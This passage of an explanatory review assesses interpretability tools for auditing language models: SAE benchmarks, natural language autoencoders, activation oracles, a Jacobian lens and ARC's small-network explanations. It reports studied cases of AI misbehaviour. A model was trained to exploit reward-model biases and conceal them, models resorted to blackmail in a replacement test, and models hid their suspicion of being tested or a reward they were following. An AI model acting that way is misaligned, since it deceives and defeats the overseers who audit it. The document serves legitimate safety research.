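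The near-tie on interpretability is less damaging than it looks because the score depends on when a latent is active, and an ordinary trained encoder determines that in the soft-frozen SAE. The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for this score, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The work on random networks is better evidence that a high score does not require the network to have learned anything.

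The number of latents helps explain the probing result. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track a concept such as "this text is in French" by chance, and the test selects those latents.

### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four designs of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once, to match the data.

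When all the features were equally common, three of the designs rebuilt about two-thirds of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of these designs had a latent pointing close to the true direction for only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, which always keeps the same number of latents for each activation, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs rebuilt about 71% of the variation, but the fourth found only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

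The fourth design's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its partly random versions again came close to the fully trained one. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those of a real network, and packing 3,200 of them into 100 dimensions makes the task hard. But the experiment shows that an SAE can rebuild activations fairly well without finding the features they are made of.

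The random baselines remove a piece of evidence that networks have features, but they are not evidence that networks lack them. If a random network or a partly random SAE can pass a test, passing it does not certify that a latent is one of the network's features. The network may still have features that the SAE missed. Most of the SAEs missed over 90% of the features in the artificial activations, which consisted of nothing but features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their results a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

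### Whether the tests are reliable

Even if the scores do not show what a network has learned, they might still help researchers tell better sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from worse ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of the tests in *SAEBench* to find out.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random choices within the test. The interpretability score averaged 0.839 and varied so little that a difference of about 0.016 between two SAEs would be reliable. Probing with one latent was noisier and would need a difference of 0.035. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE and their frozen decoder was smaller than that, at 0.03, and was not statistically significant in their own three runs either.

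A test can give the same answer every time and still measure the wrong thing, as counting the letters in each latent's label would. So Chanin also used artificial activations, this time with 16,384 known features, some of them related to one another. The experiment tested whether, among 35 SAEs, those that were better at finding the true features also got better scores. As a further check, Chanin added a perfect SAE built from the true features.

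Two of the tests did badly:

- *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all the doctors are men. It measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender. At the standard setting, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* measures whether switching off the latents for one profession harms the classifier for that profession more than the classifiers for others. At the standard setting, its scores had essentially no correlation with how well an SAE matched the true features.

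When Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and switched off 500 latents, scores on both tests got worse as training continued. Taken at face value, this would mean training makes an SAE worse.

Probing tracked the true features fairly well. Kantamneni and colleagues' version, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, did best. Chanin could not check the interpretability score this way, because artificial features have no meaning for a language model to describe. Researchers use that score to support the labels, but it remains unchecked against known features.

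Even the better tests have trouble detecting the small differences between SAEs that matter in everyday research. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, with three training runs each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished differences between the variants from noise. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and none was the interpretability score. A researcher who used interpretability scores to choose between similar SAEs would mostly be choosing at random.

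In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out another weakness. The usual average interpretability score counts every latent equally, whether it is active on one token in five or one in a million. If the most frequently active latents are the hardest to describe, a high average overstates how much of a typical activation people can interpret. They suggest giving more weight to latents that are active more often.

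### Harmful requests in unfamiliar form

A more practical way to validate an SAE is to test whether it helps people make predictions about new data. There was good reason to expect that it would. An ordinary probe uses every entry of an activation and can pick up accidental differences between its training examples, such as punctuation. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should depend on the concept it is meant to detect, and keep working when those differences change.

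Smith and colleagues tested this idea on detecting harmful requests, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Many of their 4,046 training examples were disguised. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a role, and some harmless ones asked only for the number of words in an alarming text. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets with different disguises, including jailbreaks absent from the probes' training data and requests to repeat an alarming text in capitals.

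Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A probe using a single SAE latent could not even fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers thought the SAEs might have been trained on too little conversation, so they trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations also did worse on the unfamiliar examples, which suggests that the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

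The latents did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with a bracket. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison, so the SAE may have helped the ordinary probes. But the researchers think they could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A single task might suit SAEs badly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 tasks, ranging from whether a headline made the front page to whether a sentence is grammatical. They compared SAE probes on Gemma-2-9B with five standard methods, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and a small neural network. They also made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs, by using as few as two training examples, making one answer much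 more common than the other, or mislabelling up to half the examples.

For each dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on separate validation data, because choosing by test results would reward luck. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with SAE probes added, then compared the two choices on the test data. With plenty of clean data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced. When labels were wrong, the validation data were no longer a reliable guide, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that it did no better.

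They also found a possible explanation for an earlier, more favourable result. Their SAE probes normally used only the last token of a text, and beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, that figure rose to 19.6%, but the standard methods were still limited to the last token. When the standard methods could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

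For eight tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the kind of data between training and testing, for example by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on the changed data. One task was to recognise whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 on English text, where guessing would score 0.5. On French text it scored only 0.64, because it did not activate on the French phrase. The label was accurate for English text, but anyone who took it to describe the idea of a living room would have wrongly predicted that the latent would also recognise the phrase in French.

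Some automatic labels were also wrong. One latent separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with a score of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor searching the labels for Italy would have missed it.

The best result for SAEs came from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The output of a latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly differed from the dataset's labels, and the latent was often right. A majority vote of three language models marked about a quarter of the labels as wrong. On those sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. Researchers had hoped for this kind of robustness, but it was an isolated case, and logistic regression could also find many of the errors.

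### What the probing results test

Sam Marks, who worked on the hidden-goal audit, argued in a reply to the DeepMind post that these experiments are weaker evidence about SAEs than they seem. In Marks's view, they test whether probes generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which might be false even if an SAE broke activations completely into understandable parts. Marks would consider the test fairer if people used their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use.

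Kantamneni and colleagues had tried a small version of this. For three tasks where SAE probes performed poorly on changed data, they gave a language model the labels of the eight most useful latents and had it rank them by relevance. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent improved the score, by 0.024 and 0.052. This is some evidence that labels can help, but the improvement was much smaller than the drop caused by the changed data. In the living-room case, the most relevant latent was the one that failed in French.

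The DeepMind researchers replied that they would have accepted slightly worse performance from SAE probes than from ordinary ones. They think a large gap suggests that the SAE did not find the right concept, either because it is a poor SAE or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, but it does show that an ordinary probe is the better choice for detecting harmful requests.

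Another reader raised a problem for all these studies, which is that the model may have its own concept of harmful intent that differs slightly from the dataset's. A latent for the model's concept would match the dataset's labels less well but might better predict what the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. The argument from transfer needs evidence that latents predict a model's behaviour in new situations, but both studies measured only how well probes classify text.

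### Scores that random SAEs fail

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tried to build measures that a random SAE could not pass. They used SAEs trained on two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, because people have already labelled the contents of large photograph collections. One collection has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as wing colour or breast pattern.

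Their first measure, MATCHScore, starts from these labels instead of a language model's description of each latent. For each attribute, it finds the latent, or the group of up to three latents, whose activity best matches the pictures that people labelled with that attribute. The score is high only if the latents are active on most pictures with the attribute and on few without it.

A latent could still match "spotted breast" because spotted birds tend to appear against leaves. The second measure, TAPAScore, tests for this with pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to turn a plain breast into a spotted one, for example, while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. They then calculated

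TAPAScore = average change in the latents for the added attribute − average change in the latents for the removed one

where a change is 1 if the latents switch on, −1 if they switch off and 0 otherwise. If the "spotted" latents switched on in 60% of pairs and the "plain" latents switched off in 50%, with no changes the other way, the score would be 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1.

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activity. Both baselines scored clearly lower on MATCHScore and almost zero on TAPAScore. Three older measures were less dependable: one hardly distinguished trained from random, another distinguished them on only one of the two image datasets, and the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on the third.

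The two new measures can also disagree. For one SAE design, adding latents improved the match with the bird labels, while the response to edited pictures peaked early and then got much worse. A larger SAE has more chances of a good match, and some of the matches are probably accidental. Klotz and colleagues therefore recommend SAEs of moderate size. They also recommend using both measures together.

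This is good evidence against the claim that no test can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, but the random SAE in this study was a weak baseline. None of its weights were trained, whereas Korznikov and colleagues froze only part of each baseline and trained the rest. The study also used only trained vision models, so it does not repeat Heap and colleagues' check. Finally, TAPAScore measures how latents respond to a change in the picture, not whether the vision model uses them.

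Both measures require people to choose and label the concepts first. This suits an auditor checking whether an SAE has a latent for a particular concept, but not one looking for a problem nobody has thought of. It is also much easier to give a bird a spotted breast than to produce two transcripts that differ only in whether the model intends to deceive someone.

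## Whether plain-text descriptions of activations answer the objections

An SAE can describe an activation only through its own latents, so an auditor learns nothing about concepts the SAE has missed. The labels on the latents may also be wrong. A language model could instead describe the whole activation in ordinary sentences. People could read them without assuming that the network divides into nameable parts, but they would still need to know whether the sentences were true.

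### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method that Anthropic used in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model being studied, called the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a list of numbers, with the activation inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It receives the description, but not the activation or the original text, and produces an estimate of the activation.

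Training reduces the average squared difference between the real activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

It has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a model would need to keep in mind to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse.
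2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds them from the descriptions. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style of the first stage.

Reconstruction is the criterion because nobody has a correct description of an activation to train on, whereas the activation is available for comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the share of variation in activations that the reconstructions capture. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect copy would score 1. Their NLAs scored 0.3–0.4 after the first stage and 0.6–0.8 at the end.

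The loss does not require readable text. In early runs without the first stage, some verbalizers produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers tested whether the finished NLAs had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

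### Why good reconstructions can come from false sentences

Suppose a model has read a review of a café in Lisbon, and the verbalizer describes the text as a review of a café in Porto. If the reconstructor has learned to associate "Porto" with Portuguese settings in general, the false detail helps it rebuild the activation, so deleting "Porto" would make the reconstruction worse even though the description would be more accurate.

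Šekrst and Geld's central criticism in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) is that a description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation represents or does. Reconstruction tests only whether the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports real cases like the Porto example, in which reconstruction depends on the wording of a false claim.

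Small falsehoods in a description are especially hard to detect by rebuilding the activation from it and comparing the result with the original. In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this kind of comparison could match descriptions perfectly to their own activations, but it did not separate a true description from a fluent one with a single false claim. Changing one token turned the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, when it was already 22 degrees away from the true activation.

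Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims in their own NLA's descriptions. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. On average, removing a true claim harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims. Despite this difference, the share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

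Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved. They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. One language model, which saw only the descriptions, answered questions about the original text and picked its true continuation from ten options. Another checked each claim in the descriptions against the text.

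| Model | Questions about the text answered correctly | True continuation picked | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were therefore both informative and mostly unsupported. The last column may overstate how often they were wrong about the model, because a correct report of a thought that the text does not imply would count as unsupported. But many errors were plain. For a text giving a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one NLA's description offered three different names, all wrong. Lek and colleagues also cite a study in which NLAs trained from different starting descriptions reached similar reconstruction accuracy, although some made much less plausible claims than others.

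Part of the problem may be that the reconstructor has to give a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the other two still average to zero, so the expected error of the best guess does not fall and the verbalizer gets no reward for the information. Lek and colleagues' Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), "horizontal" identifies (1, 0) as the right answer. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims. However, it still rewards prediction rather than truth, so it reduces the problem but does not remove it.

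### Suspicions the model does not mention

Auditors mainly want NLAs to reveal what a model leaves out of its answers, such as a suspicion that someone is testing it. To measure this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model check whether any of the NLA descriptions of those tokens referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% in ordinary conversations.

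Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. They compared tests with real use, and they also steered the model towards and against the idea of being tested, which made the measure rise and fall accordingly. They then rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

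Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A representation of artificial-looking prompts or of benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. Some of the flagged descriptions support their reading. One for SWE-bench described the text only as consistent with that benchmark's format, which a model could recognise without suspecting anything about its present situation.

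The measure can also miss suspicion that the model states in its written reasoning. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the model wrote that it suspected a test in more responses than the measure flagged. The 50 sampled tokens usually missed the short passage where the model stated its suspicion, and the descriptions of tokens near that passage did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing tests, not for estimating how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

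### Editing a description to change the output

If a description captures something the model uses, changing the description should make it possible to change the output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference:

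steering direction = ĥ from the edited description − ĥ from the original description

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have just made that word more likely. In a second experiment that avoided this problem, the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then changed the reward for even numbers to a penalty in the descriptions, and the resulting direction produced odd answers more often than a random direction did. They take this as evidence that the description captured the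 model's belief about the reward.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the result shows only that the activation affects the choice. Because the direction contains the content of the edit, it might act like an extra line in the prompt, whatever the original activation represented. The model's preference for even numbers also changed with small details of the prompt and sampling, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Even so, the edits predicted which way the effect would go, unlike the "unsafe and risky code" latent in Mythos Preview.

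### A comparison on the hidden-goal audit

In his account of the 2025 hidden-goal audit, Amodei did not say how much the interpretability tools had contributed. To find out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the audited model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented research about 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools, and succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting the biases.

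Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed separate habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented research, they found that research almost immediately and the NLA made no difference.

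This is the best evidence that NLAs are useful, though most audits failed. The NLA also worked at a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found the relevant feature. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the underlying idea. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

The source of the successful descriptions is also uncertain. The verbalizer began as a copy of the audited model, so it too had learned about the invented research, and it may sometimes have described the biases from its own memory rather than from the activation. Such a description would still help an auditor, but it would not show that the method reads activations.

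### Activation oracles

This ambiguity affects every method that uses a language model to interpret activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. The better method answered 64% correctly from a Llama model's activations, the same score the Llama model got when given only the original text. With a Ministral model, accuracy was 68% from the text and 61% from the activations. When Li and colleagues made the facts stored in the interpreting model differ from those stored in the model being interpreted, the answers often came from the interpreting model's own facts.

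Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations, in *Activation Oracles* (December 2025). They trained it on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words before or after the point the activations came from. The answers are known in advance, so training can reward correct answers directly instead of relying on reconstruction.

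Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that concealed information, to rule out answers drawn from the text or the oracle's memory. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 of these models to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, so it could not have learned the secret words in training. It named the correct word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On a test of hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On three of four auditing tasks, the oracle matched or beat every other method, including those that used only prompts.

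These results are better evidence that text can convey what is in an activation, but the oracle was wrong about the secret word nearly four times out of five. It also answers without signalling uncertainty when it has little information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a good score on ordinary tasks may show only that the oracle recovered the surrounding text from the activation and answered from that text.

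Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained simple oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by about ten percentage points. They also point out that an oracle can make up an answer based on the question. If an auditor asks whether a model thinks its user is Russian, "yes" may be a guess, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without that hint. An oracle is more convenient than an NLA if the auditor knows what to ask, but less convenient otherwise.

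### What a model can report

Both methods use a language model to describe activations, so they may depend on how much of its own processing a model can express. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) identifies a small set of representations that a model can report and use for reasoning, alongside much more processing that it cannot report.

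The method starts from small changes. Changing an activation slightly also changes the final layer, from which the model scores every word in its vocabulary. The effect varies with the context, so Anthropic averaged it over a thousand prompts, and over the current position in the text and all later ones. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in the activation)

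word scores = W × J × h

where h is the activation, J is a grid of numbers for its layer, and W is the set of weights that turns the final layer into word scores. The words with the highest scores are those that the activation tends to make the model more likely to write, now or later. Anthropic calls this the Jacobian lens. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

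The lens gives each word a direction. "J-space" is Anthropic's name for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions. In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are typically active at once, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in activations.

This small part strongly influences reasoning. When Anthropic swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also found directions for the unspoken concept without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as expected 61% of the time, and swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time. When Anthropic held the J-space fixed, swapping the outside part worked only 6% of the time.

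Other abilities bypass the J-space. Anthropic gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then reported that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in its language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When the model continued a text with lines of regular length, it broke lines in the right places without any numbers appearing in the lens. Numbers appeared only when a question required the model to state or use the length.

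Anthropic also suppressed the ten strongest word directions at each position. Under the heaviest suppression, the model's accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, but it still classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

### How much a description can cover

The J-space carries little of the variation but much of the reasoning that auditors care about, so the 10% figure does not mean that words can cover only a tenth of behaviour. When Anthropic removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail test, the share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Because a small part of the variation can have a large effect on behaviour, reconstruction scores do not show how much of a model's behaviour an NLA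 or an SAE explains.

People may also be able to describe processing that the model itself cannot report. Anyone can understand the sentence "the model keeps track of how long the line is", even though the lens shows no sign of this tracking while the model is breaking lines. It is less clear whether an automatic method would produce that sentence. An NLA's training rewards it for capturing the whole activation, including the part outside the J-space, but its verbalizer is a copy of the model and might miss the same things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a planted trigger for bad behaviour, which other tools might detect but the model might be unable to put into words.

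Anthropic does not claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a dangerous model. Harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might bypass the J-space, as line-breaking does. The lens can also only pick up concepts with a one-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network.

Even a true description has limits as an explanation. An NLA describes one activation at one layer, so it may show that the model represents both a rule and a plan to break it, without showing how one affects the other. The descriptions also add up to more text than anyone can read. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about size therefore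 still applies, even though each description is short enough to read.

### Descriptions as leads

Anthropic responds to the charge that the descriptions contain invented details by saying that researchers should treat them as hypotheses and test them by other means. Its best example concerns early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They later found such examples, so the discovery holds even if many details in the descriptions were false.

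In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. The researchers tested this idea by tracing the computation with SAE latents, the nameable parts used in an older kind of interpretability. They found that a latent for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model used the tool and outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

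These cases show that a description can be useful even when some of its sentences are false, but they are successes that the researchers chose to report. Apart from the hidden-goal audit, there is no count of how often a description misleads an investigator. Some hypotheses are also much easier to test than others. Researchers can search for faulty training data, but they have no independent record of whether a model believed it was being tested.

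Anthropic announced the method as a way of turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who hasn't seen the descriptions tested might therefore take one as a reliable report of what the model was thinking, or take the absence of a worrying one as proof that nothing is wrong. The blackmail test shows why the second inference is unsafe, since the sampled descriptions often failed to mention a suspicion that the model had written down.

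## Whether explanations no person reads can be found in practice

People can't misread an explanation that only an algorithm uses, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still has to find such explanations. It has fully explained a trained network with ten weights and more or less explained one with 32, but it has not managed to explain one with 432. It can also beat sampling on networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, but only if they are untrained.

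### Ten weights and 40 bits

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a set of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights it had trained on simple tasks. Language models can easily do these tasks, so ARC considers understanding the small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large one.

The networks it has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the numbers one at a time and keep a short list h, which they update at each step:

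new h = ReLU(A × old h + B × next number)

A and B are grids of weights. A third grid turns the final h into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. ARC wants to deduce from the weights how often the network is right.

The smallest network reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it just has to pick the smaller one. Its answer depends on the difference between its two scores, which always has the form

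difference = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. Their values depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions the input falls in. In four of these regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the network is always right. The other two regions contain the line where x₀ and x₁ are equal. There, a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the line at which the network switches its answer is tilted very slightly away from the correct one. The tilts in the two regions add up to about 1/2,048 of a radian, and a full circle is 2π radians, so

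error rate ≈ (1/2,048) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. The deduction takes a few operations, while measuring the rate this precisely would take tens of thousands of samples.

ARC also graded the explanation by surprise accounting, which adds the bits it costs to state the explanation to the bits of behaviour it leaves unexplained:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
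| Whether each of the four weights in A is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to one part in 2¹¹ in the other two | 22 |
| What remains unexplained | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. It thinks a total of 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal to get such high accuracy. But it has no exact count of the bits of optimisation to compare with the 40.

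Checking regions one by one would not work for much larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The 32-weight network reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. To explain it, ARC used approximate symmetries between regions to reduce the checking. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, though ARC is less sure that they amount to full understanding. In both cases, ARC learned enough to build a better network by hand, which is right 100% of the time for two numbers and 99.99% for three.

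### Five neurons with clear meanings

The 432-weight network reads ten numbers and has 16 neurons, one for each entry of h. It is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, so ARC looked for features, as most interpretability researchers would. It worked out from the weights what five of the neurons compute. Suppose the network has read the numbers 3, 9, 7 and 5, in that order:

| Neuron | Approximate meaning | Value |
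|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number so far, ignoring the latest | 9 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 4 |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the second-latest number | 4 |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the third-latest number | 2 |

Neuron 1 has a lower value than neuron 7, so the third-latest number must be the largest. The second-largest is 2 more than the latest number, which makes it 7.

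These features are unusually well supported because ARC can write each one's meaning as a formula and derive it from the weights, whereas an SAE latent's automatic label is a guess based on examples. ARC also used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. Its neurons compute ten maximums, each leaving out a different number.

But ARC could not turn these features into an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the hand-built version. The five meanings are also only approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons become more complex. Someone who knew the five features could explain how the network often gets the right answer, but not why it fails about one time in 21.

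This is a problem for the view that interpretability should aim mainly to find nameable features. The names here are accurate, and researchers know how the neurons produce their values, but they still can't predict how often the network fails, and failures matter most in a safety audit.

This is equally a problem for ARC, which has no unreadable explanation that does better. ARC says matching sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough, and has set this as a public challenge. It suggests testing a method on many slightly altered copies of the network, because a single estimate could be close by luck.

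A reader of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), an essay on ARC's plans, claims to have solved the network but has not released the code. The claimed accuracy matches an estimate from sampling to six decimal places. Sampling has random error, so such a close match suggests that the calculation used the sampled answers instead of deducing the accuracy independently. In the same discussion, Christiano said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be "a huge milestone" for ARC.

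### Estimating random networks

ARC has made more progress on networks whose weights are still random. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are stacks of layers without a language model's attention heads. The method uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, without running the network.

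Instead of following individual inputs, the method follows the statistics of all possible inputs. Take a neuron that multiplies two independent inputs by 0.6 and 0.8, adds the results and applies a ReLU. If each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the sum does too, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average of a ReLU over that curve is

1 ÷ √(2π) ≈ 0.399

A sampler would need many runs to get close to this number.

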